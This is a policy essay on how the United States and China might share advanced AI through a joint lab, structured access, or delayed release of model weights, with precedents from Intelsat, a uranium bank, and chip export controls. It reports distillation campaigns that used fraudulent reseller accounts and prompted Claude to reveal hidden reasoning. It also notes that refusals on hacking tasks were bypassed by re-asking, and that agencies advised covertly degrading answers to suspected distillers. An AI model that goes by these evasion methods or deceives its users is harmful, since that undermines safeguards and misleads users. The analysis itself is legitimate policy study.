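Unlike in 1946, neither country has a monopoly, which favors Goldstein and Salib. The Star's *Strengthened China-US AI ties stressed* (2026) reports a Stanford estimate that the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, while Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. These estimates measure different things, and neither includes America's larger stock of chips, but the first step would be less lopsided than in 1946. The order of steps would still cause trouble, because a leading company would have to be merged into the lab before the lab became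 the best in the world, and that company's secrets could not be recovered if the project failed.

### Two owners and one off switch

Goldstein and Salib do not say where the lab would be or who would have the final word. An organization with many members can weight their votes and require a large majority for important decisions. With two members, any weighting leaves only three possible rules: one member decides alone, both must agree, or either can act without the other.

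Neither government would accept a lab that the other controlled, so both would probably have to approve each large training run, and either could block one. That might be good for safety, but it would also let either government delay the lab's work whenever that suited it. The other would then want to keep its own project in reserve, which the joint lab was supposed to make unnecessary.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a technical version of such a rule, in which training runs could start only with digital keys held by the major powers. They think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own, which is an argument for putting the lab in neither country. Their low-tech alternative is to build the lab where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons. Taiwan's chip factories are already vulnerable in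 roughly this way.

A strike could stop the lab's next model, but it could not recover a copy that one side had already taken. The host country would also have to accept being a target. Cryptographic keys are still a research idea, so Finke plans a treaty on the assumption that governments will not be able to switch off each other's AI.

### How Intelsat shared a satellite system

Governments have jointly run a commercially and strategically valuable technology through the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat). Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines Intelsat's early years in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

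The United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. It chose a shared one largely because it wanted influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and because the likely alternative was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested in the system, paid to use it, shared the returns and received free access to the project's inventions and technical data. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

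The founders allotted votes by use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States got 60.1 percent, and a limit on the votes of new members kept its share from ever falling below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent beyond the American share, so Washington had to win over at least some Europeans. On matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

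In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, and under them COMSAT began to hand over management. The system already covered the world by the time of the moon landing broadcast in 1969.

Intelsat was less successful at including a rival. Washington kept the first negotiations out of the UN, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them. The Soviet Union set up a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971 and stayed outside Intelsat for most of the organization's time as an intergovernmental body. By 1979, however, ground stations in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania were using Intelsat's satellites, so a rival could use the service without owning a share or having a vote.

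Intelsat also depended on separating civilian from military uses. The permanent agreement limited military use of its satellites, and armed forces built their own classified systems. Rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads, stayed largely under American control, while information about ground stations spread widely. A frontier model's uses are harder to separate in this way, because the same weights can help design a drug or plan a cyberattack. Forethought accepts that the military value of AGI makes sharing harder and suggests limiting full access to a few founding members, perhaps the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The precedent therefore offers more support for a project among allies than for a joint lab with China.

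### Splitting the chips equally

The equal split of inference compute may be the hardest part of the plan for an American government to accept. If the United States has ten units of computing power to China's one, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, an equal split would give each country 5.5. The United States would hand over 45 percent of its chips, or their use, to a country whose access to chips it now restricts.

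Splitting only the lab's own chips would require a smaller transfer from the United States but do less to balance power. Suppose the United States put two of its ten units into the lab, China put in its only unit, and each then received half of the three for running models. The United States would have 9.5 units and China 1.5, a ratio of more than six to one. Goldstein and Salib would have to choose between a larger transfer that Washington would almost certainly refuse and a lab that left China able to run far fewer copies than the United States.

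Checking the split would be easier than checking whether someone is secretly developing a better model. Data centers are large, and Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a ledger that would track every important chip from the factory. Some analysts think this is feasible because so few companies make the most advanced chips, but a ledger based on those companies would miss some of the chips China makes for itself. The ledger would also have to count training chips, since they can usually run models too.

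Small errors in counting chips matter less under a joint lab than under a ban on development. If each country had 100 units of computing power and one hid another 10, it could run a tenth more copies of the same model. But a secret training run on those hidden chips might produce a better model, so inspectors would need to find large hidden stocks quickly. Finke cites data showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about four months, so an annual count would be too slow.

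Equal chips do not guarantee equal output either. The two versions of the model could differ in size, and a government that learned to run its version twice as efficiently could run twice as many copies on the same chips. Inspectors could count processors without detecting these differences.

### A lab that has to stay ahead

The joint lab that Goldstein and Salib propose would keep the two countries level only while it was the best in the world. It would compete with American and Chinese companies that did not join, and perhaps with other governments. If it were a year ahead of its fastest competitor, it could pause for six months to test a model and still be six months ahead, but once it had used up its lead, it would have to move as fast as that competitor. More state money and chips might also bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

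One attraction of an international monopoly on the most advanced AI is that a lab with no serious competitors could slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this option alongside rules against the spread of AI and limits on its development checked by inspectors. One international body would control the resources needed for the most advanced AI, and countries would share the benefits under agreed rules. The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Monitoring would be less intrusive than under a cap on training, because inspectors would mostly have to check that nobody outside has enough chips, rather than find out what each country is doing with its chips. The body might control the supply of advanced chips and keep its training methods secret.

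If bigger projects keep an advantage in AI, a monopoly might need little enforcement. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if major powers such as the United States and the EU pooled their resources, their joint project might get so far ahead that others gave up. But if China were among those others, it would face permanent inferiority, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to resist by sabotage. A monopoly on the most advanced AI also wouldn't help much if a small group could make a biological weapon with weaker models. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that preventing this would require worldwide checks as well.

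Their main worry is that a state or group of states could capture the body and exclude the rest, which poorer countries would have good reason to fear. Finke raises the related possibility that a global development project could outgrow the governments that founded it. In the 1940s, supporters of an atomic agency could answer such fears by pointing out that it would have no bombers to deliver its weapons. The comparison with AI is weak, because a body that controlled the world's most capable AI might find other ways to use power. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude only that it is too early to say which kind of regime is most feasible.

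### Proposals that leave China outside

The idea of a single project predates Goldstein and Salib. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, cites an earlier proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium. The consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban elsewhere. More recent plans have mostly been less ambitious about including China.

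The most concrete proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other founders together 15 percent. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. To stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI was built, all founders would have access to kill switches in the data centers, and each would hold part of the encrypted weights.

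| Proposal | Members | Who decides | Frontier development outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint lab (Goldstein and Salib) | United States and China | Unspecified | Continues, but is meant to fall behind |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | United States and eight allies, with others free to join | Weighted votes, with an American majority | Members stop it, and other countries that continue lose AI trade |
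| International monopoly (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Ideally all countries | An international body under agreed rules | Impossible without the monopoly's resources |

The January 2026 plan would invite China to join later as an ordinary member, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Forethought does not expect Washington to accept China as a founder. A country that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. This could be a good offer for a small country, but China would be giving up its own frontier program to join a project in which the United States could win most votes alone. Forethought also wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It accepts that AGI would come earlier in exchange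 for a lead long enough for the project to pause and resume development. If China stayed out, it would face the kind of lead it fears.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. If Washington excluded the allies, they could build their own project, but the paper presents this as a poor second choice because it would draw resources away from the American project and slow it relative to China.

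The economist Stephen Roach is closer to Goldstein and Salib. In *From Russia With Love*, he takes the International Space Station as a model for scientific work between the United States and China, since Americans and Russians have run it together through bad relations. But neither country could use the station to win a war. According to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*, Khrushchev refused Kennedy's proposal for a joint flight to the moon partly because he feared exposing Soviet defense secrets. Rockets were militarily important then, as frontier models are now.

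Official cooperation is still far from a joint lab. Roach notes that the science agreement the two countries renewed in December 2024 leaves out AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) support talks between the two governments but want them limited to exchanging technical best practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, but a joint lab would have to address both first.

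## Can a rival be given use of a model without the model itself?

A joint laboratory would require both governments to pool their best AI work. Structured access requires much less, because the leader keeps its model and only lets the laggard use it. *Structured access* (2022), an early paper on the idea, contrasts this controlled use with releasing the software itself.

A user sends a request to the owner's data center, where software checks the account and its remaining quota and often screens the request for signs of misuse. The model runs on the owner's chips, and the user receives the answer. The owner can record the exchange, refuse the request, slow the service down or close the account. Because the user never holds the weights, they cannot train away the model's refusals. According to the 2022 paper, the owner has to limit what people do with the system and stop them from getting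 around those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it. Both are easier when the model runs in the cloud than on the user's own machines.

The screening is far from perfect. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the leading American companies had had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they had to weigh prevention against easy access. A rival state would make that trade-off harder, because the model's owner would want to monitor the rival closely and the rival would especially resent this.

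### What the laggard gains and lacks

The laggard gets useful output, such as working code or the analysis of an experiment, and it keeps whatever it makes with that output even if the service ends. It also gains computing power, because its requests run on the leader's chips. Suppose again that the United States has ten units of computing power to China's one, and sets aside one of its ten to serve Chinese users. China would then have the use of two units and the United States nine, so the American advantage would fall from 10:1 to 4.5:1.

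The leader could restore the old ratio in an afternoon by cutting off the rival's access. An American order already cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026.

The laggard would also have little privacy. The owner could read the questions its engineers ask, which show what they are building and where they are stuck. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies shutting out Chinese-controlled firms partly by arguing that the authorities can compel them to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about an American company. The armed forces would risk the most, because they would be revealing their plans to an adversary that could switch off the service when a war began. The owner would probably forbid military use anyway.

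Whether access levels power or deepens dependence depends on what the laggard does with its own program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's service is worth 100 a year to the laggard, the laggard's own best model is worth 60, and maintaining its own program costs 10. The leader cuts off the service with probability c. A laggard that relies entirely on the service can expect 100(1 − c), while one that keeps its program as insurance can expect 100(1 − c) + 60c − 10. Giving up the program is the better choice only if c is below one in six. The example leaves out the value of reaching the most powerful AI first, and including it would lower that threshold.

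A laggard that keeps its own AI program while using the leader's model gains from access and risks little. Dropping the program would bring slightly larger gains each year but make the laggard dependent on the leader. Few Chinese officials would accept that dependence on the basis of an ordinary customer contract.

### Designs to reassure the user

The safeguards in structured access are largely powers the owner holds over the user, so anything that reassures the user is likely to weaken some of them.

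A neutral body with staff from several countries could run the service, so that the owner would no longer read the requests or decide who loses access. But the body would need the weights, or machines that hold them, and would have to guard them against intelligence agencies that the best American companies cannot reliably stop. It would also be worse at spotting misuse than the developer, which knows the model better and can compare suspicious requests with those of its other customers.

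An agreement could instead guarantee a quota, such as a fixed number of requests a day. This would limit the owner's power to cut a user off, which it most needs when its other safeguards fail. An exception for misuse would restore that power, but somebody would have to decide what counts as misuse, and a leader looking for a way out of the agreement could always find some.

A quota also sets how much a rival can use a model, but the rival can't easily check the quality of the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies advised AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). That may be a sensible defense against copying, but it gives a rival government reason to wonder whether it would get the full model. The government could compare answers to the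 same questions sent through the official channel and through anonymous accounts, but using anonymous accounts would break the rules.

Hosting the model in a third country would put the machines beyond the leader's police and courts, but the host could seize the weights or let the laggard's agents get to them. If the owner controlled the machines remotely, the weights would be safer, but the owner could still turn the service off. In either case, any guarantee of access would cover only the model already installed, because the owner could decline to send the next one.

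### The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

The closest precedent for guaranteed access comes from nuclear power. A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad depends on sellers who may refuse for political reasons. It can protect itself by enriching uranium at home, but an enrichment plant can also make material for bombs. Supporters of a fuel bank hoped that a guaranteed supply would remove one reason to build such plants.

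In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett toward a uranium reserve that the agency would own, provided that it raised $100 million elsewhere. By May 2009 the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had contributed enough to meet that condition, and the agency's Board of Governors approved the reserve in December 2010, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). Kazakhstan provided the site. Although companies trade uranium every day, the facility took 11 years to open. It opened in 2017, and the agency signed contracts to buy the uranium in 2018, as The Diplomat (2019) reports.

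The IAEA describes the bank as a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly one full load for a large power reactor. A member state can apply only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted the fuel supply to a nuclear power plant and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must also comply with an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to inspection. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed. Because member states agreed the criteria in advance, they do not have to vote during a crisis. The recipient then signs a supply agreement. Under the terms set out by the IAEA (2017), it may use the uranium only as power reactor fuel, never for military purposes, and may not enrich it further or re-export it without the agency's consent.

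Russia has run a similar reserve at Angarsk under the IAEA since 2010, but Russia owns the uranium there, whereas the agency owns the stock in Kazakhstan. An American company's service with an international supervisor would resemble Angarsk. A model owned by an international body, as the Kazakh stock is, would reassure China more.

No state is known to have given up enrichment because of the bank. The bank does not require it, and the IAEA states that members keep their right to develop their own fuel plants. The United Arab Emirates did renounce enrichment, but in a 2009 agreement with the United States, before the Board had approved the bank. Iran kept enriching after the bank opened. The bank's eligibility rules may partly explain this, because a government that expects an embargo often also expects to be accused of breaking its safeguards agreement, which would make it ineligible.

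An AI reserve might hold an older model and enough chips to run it, under an international body that would give a state in good standing access if the owner cut it off. In the example above, the laggard could then safely drop its program if the chance that both the owner's service and the reserve failed was below one in six, which is much easier to achieve than one in six for the service alone. But uranium bought in 2018 will still run a reactor, while a language model from 2018 is obsolete. Somebody would have to restock an AI reserve every year or so, and the leader could refuse. A model's answers can also be used to train another model, whereas burning reactor fuel doesn't help anyone learn to enrich uranium.

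### American companies that refuse Chinese customers

No American laboratory offers China anything like a guaranteed service. OpenAI has never made ChatGPT available in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking requests from there to its programming interface. As of January 2025, Google did not offer its models in China either. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported in September 2025 that some people in China still reached ChatGPT and Claude through VPN services, which disguise a user's location.

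Anthropic's terms already excluded users in China. On September 4, 2025, the company extended the exclusion to any organization majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an excluded region, wherever it operates. Anthropic wanted to stop Chinese firms from gaining access through foreign subsidiaries because it thought they might serve military customers or distill its models. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

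These bans may work against a leader that wants its rival to stay dependent. RTÉ reported that the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of Chinese models. This is a journalist's remark rather than a measured effect, and Beijing would probably have backed its own companies anyway. But it does fit the example, since the bans make a cut-off certain.

### Answers as training data

A rival that can only query a model can still copy some of its abilities through distillation. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model thousands of requests that exercise a chosen skill, filters the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about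 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because it reuses the result of one expensive query. The student does not acquire all the teacher's abilities, and training it still takes chips.

Reports of Chinese developers doing this at scale go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data from OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. The accusations became much more specific in 2026. The largest are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the Indian outlet ThePrint, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*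 (2026).

| Accusation in 2026 | Accused | Alleged scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges from April 22 to June 5 | Lawfare |
| Anthropic, September | Seven laboratories | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July by Alibaba alone | ThePrint |
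| OpenAI, September 30 | Moonshot | Related activity by more than 15,000 users since July | IBTimes UK |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so nobody should add them together.

In the February case, Anthropic says it identified DeepSeek by its accounts' synchronized activity and shared payment methods, and Moonshot by details attached to its requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some requests had Claude grade other answers, which produced scores for training the student model. Others had Claude write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, because companies usually hide much of a model's step-by-step reasoning and a student learns a lot from it. The laboratories allegedly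 got around the ban on China by buying access from resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Only the accusers can see most of this evidence. Anthropic sells a product that competes with the models it complains about, and it uses the accusations to argue for export controls. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would prove the campaigns took place. The advisory that NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on September 8 adds some support, since the agencies may have their own sources. They call distillation the "core" of how the six companies they name build models, and say that the well-known $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training cost leaves out the price of the data it took. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) lists an allegation that Moonshot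 used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

The Chinese papers that Reuters reviewed leave little doubt that distillation from American models is common in China. But they describe open and mostly modest use, not covert campaigns with millions of requests. Such campaigns probably took place, because the accounts of several American companies closely agree, but the figures for their size come from the companies themselves. Not every Chinese developer seems to have distilled rival models. ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

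### The Chinese replies

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory the next day. In the translation published in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It says American companies' own reports show them extensively distilling Chinese models, and it complains that some of those companies write unfair geographic restrictions into their user agreements. The complaint about restrictions has some force, because Chinese customers cannot openly buy what their government is accused of letting companies steal. The point about Chinese models is weaker, because publishing weights for anyone to use is different from selling answers on condition that the buyer does not train a competitor.

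In an interview for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Chinese officials have been less dismissive in private. Reuters reports that at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, without promising anything concrete.

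The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Bessent's argument that China can never get ahead by distilling. The Shanghai researchers made a similar point when they warned that relying heavily on it could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A laggard that only copied answers would stay behind, but copying could save time and chips for one that also does good research.

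Anthropic thinks distilled models are also unlikely to retain its safeguards, which structured access is meant to preserve. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can use the capabilities gained through distillation.

Owners can reduce how much leaks through distillation. Anthropic said in the autumn that early evidence suggested its new defenses had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. IBTimes UK summarizes a report in which anonymous sources say that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI, whose defenses were looser, and relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Neither company had confirmed this, and Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. If the report is right, the amount that leaks depends on the provider with the weakest defenses.

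An official service for China would make it harder to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers it receives. If 100 million people there each sent one request a day, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba over three months would equal about a day and a half of normal traffic. The owner would know its customers by name and could make distillation a breach of an agreement between governments, which it cannot do while the customers hide behind resellers. But nobody can yet inspect a finished model and prove whose answers it was trained on.

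## Would releasing older models after a fixed delay cap the gap?

Distillation lets some of a model's abilities leak on a timetable the leader does not choose. Under a delayed-release agreement, the leader would hand over each model, including its weights, a set number of months after finishing it, such as twelve. It could give the model to the rival government alone or publish the weights openly.

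The leader would always have a better model than the ones it released, and it could use its head start for testing. The delay would limit how far behind the laggard could fall. This resembles Stafford and Trager's bargain, except that releases follow a fixed schedule and the laggard doesn't have to stop its own research.

### What six months is worth

A fixed delay fixes the gap in time. What that means for the gap in ability depends on how fast models improve.

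One way to measure a model's ability is by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose that this length doubles every four months. A six-month delay covers one and a half doublings, so the released model can handle tasks about 35 percent as long as those the leader's newest model can handle. A twelve-month delay covers three doublings and leaves the rival with a model that can handle tasks only one eighth as long as the leader's.

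These ratios stay constant as long as the doubling time does, but the difference in hours keeps growing. Suppose the leader's best model manages 16-hour tasks today, and the rival depends on models six months old, which manage tasks of about 6 hours. The gap is about 10 hours. A year from now, the figures are 128 and 45 hours, and the gap is 83 hours. Two years from now, they are 1,024 and 362 hours, and the gap is 662 hours, or more than 16 working weeks.

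In general, a delay of d months with a doubling time of T months leaves the rival at 2^(−d/T) of the leader's level. The result is very sensitive to T:

| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 35% | 13% |
| 6 months | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months | 13% | 2% | 0.02% |

If AI begins to speed up AI research, the doubling time T will shrink, and a delay fixed in months would let the rival fall furthest behind just when a lead mattered most. The two sides could instead set the delay at one doubling time, which would hold the rival at half the leader's level. They would then have to agree on how fast models were improving. The leader would have the best data and could lengthen the delay by reporting slow progress.

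The gap does not grow on another scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It is published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, so a six-month delay always means a seven-point gap. Equal steps on the index probably correspond to equal multiples of task length, so the two scales need not conflict.

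Neither scale is enough to determine what a rival should fear. If a model can do something decisive, such as disabling an enemy's air defenses, the rival cares how many months the leader alone can do it. A six-month delay guarantees the leader six months of sole use. That may be tolerable while no single model is decisive, but once one is, the release policy doesn't protect the rival.

### Is the declared newest model the newest?

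The laggard would also have to trust the leader's account of what it had finished. If the leader hid each model for six months before declaring it, a six-month delay would in effect be twelve months. With a four-month doubling time, the laggard would fall from 35 percent of the leader's level to 13 percent without any visible breach.

Testing the released file would help only a little. The laggard could compare it with the service that the leader's companies had sold six months earlier to confirm that the two models match, but it could not detect a better model that the companies had kept for themselves. Epoch AI's list of systems includes one such model, a mathematics assistant from Google DeepMind marked as unreleased. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reads Epoch's work as implying that unpublished models make the true lead longer than the measured one.

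It is also hard to say when a model is finished, because companies train a base model, then train it further, and sell several versions. If the delay started at the public launch, the leader could use a model privately for research and never launch it. If it started at the end of training, the leader could postpone the release by continuing to train. Starting the delay when a training run passed a set amount of computing power would be harder to evade, but inspectors would need to see inside the leader's data centers.

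A delayed-release rule would be harder to verify than limits on chip exports. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, requires an independent American laboratory to test samples of the chips before they leave for China, to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter declared. Under delayed release, someone would have to confirm that the leader is not keeping back something more powerful, which nobody can do by examining what it released. Chipmakers also have to advertise their best product to sell it, whereas an AI company can profit from a model that outsiders never see.

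### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of the model's safeguards, as it would if the weights were stolen. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports that it got past the few refusals DeepSeek's V4-Pro gave on hacking tasks by asking again, without having to retrain the model.

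Giving the file only to the rival government would keep it from criminals at first, but that government could publish it, lose it to a thief, or pass it to an ally.

The delay does give defenders time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with the best systems can prepare. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument about rogue AI. If closed models turn out to be safe and open ones dangerous, the closed models would have about six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. An agreed release date would make this window predictable, so a hospital or a software company would know how long it had to prepare.

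Even with a fixed delay, defenders might not be ready when a model is released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Once such a model is out, defenders have to get fixes to users before attackers can exploit them, every month and in every program.

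The obvious remedy is to exempt dangerous models from the release rule. Anthropic supports open weights for models without dangerous capabilities, but according to Astral Codex Ten the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The exemption would then cover most new models worth having. It would also let the leader withhold the models that frighten its rival, on safety grounds that might be sincere.

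Released models cannot be taken back, so the laggard keeps everything it has received even if the leader stops releasing more. It is no worse off for having taken part, unless it cut back its own research in the meantime.

### The delay that already exists

Closed American models already lead the best open-weight models by several months, and the best open models have recently been Chinese. That lag is therefore a rough measure of how far China is behind the United States.

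| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their hacking figures don't establish a trend. AISI's range also combines a four-month lag on short exercises with one of almost seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI trusts the second result less because it ran fewer tests of that kind.

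The general estimates are probably too low. Epoch puts the 2026 gap at eight index points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that the real lag is almost twice what the public ones show. Some of that difference may arise because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, which may serve degraded versions.

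A developer's own figures can make the gap look smaller still. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported that the model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch's broader index of hacking ability puts the same model six to seven months behind the best closed models.

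All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones, so they don't predict how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match them. A later British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 found it stronger than any earlier open model but still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

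If China is four to seven months behind, a twelve-month delay would give its developers models that are mostly worse than the ones they can already download from each other. Such a delay would be useful only if the gap widened, for instance because export controls left China short of chips. A two-month delay would help China at once, but the United States would lose most of its lead and much of its time for testing. A six-month delay is close to the present gap, so its value would change with every new estimate of that gap.

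OpenAI has come closest to trying this. On August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Epoch scored it between o1-mini and o1, which OpenAI had released eight to eleven months earlier. But gpt-oss-120b was a separate model, so OpenAI shared an older level of ability without releasing the weights of an old flagship.

### From two generations ahead to the H200

Washington has long experience with releasing older chips after a delay. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. That approach works much like a delay, since each new product makes an older one exportable. Sullivan said that the United States now had to keep the largest lead it could in technologies such as advanced chips. On October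 7 the government imposed controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts.

The January 2026 rule partly returned to the earlier policy. Officials now consider each application to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China on its merits instead of presuming denial. The chips must stay below fixed limits on processing power and memory speed. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. One stated purpose is to keep China's advanced computing capability from exceeding America's, a much more modest aim than keeping the largest possible lead.

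The government can ration chips in this way because each one is a separate object. If it sent out half as many copies of a model file as American users have, the recipients could make more. The performance limits also differ from a fixed delay because they do not rise automatically when American chips improve. Officials must make a new decision each time to keep the gap from widening.

The officials have disagreed with one another. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the head of the export-control office had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. By May 11 the office had approved about 880,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions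 are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has identified as having links to the Chinese military. But Nvidia says it made only limited shipments and has since stopped.

In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly complained that President Trump had wanted China to receive nothing better than the H100, the H200's predecessor (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). A week later, he said the restrictions on older chips were adequate.

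Between those two remarks, the government closed another route, through which Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centers. Under a rule announced on November 16, exporters need a license to supply any data center that will give companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too. The announcement came as Trump left to meet Xi Jinping. He often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

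Beijing would judge an offer of a twelve-month release schedule by American policy on older chips, which has changed direction twice since 2022. The November rule came out in the week of a summit. Chinese planners would have little reason to rely on a promise of next year's model unless something stronger than current policy backed it.

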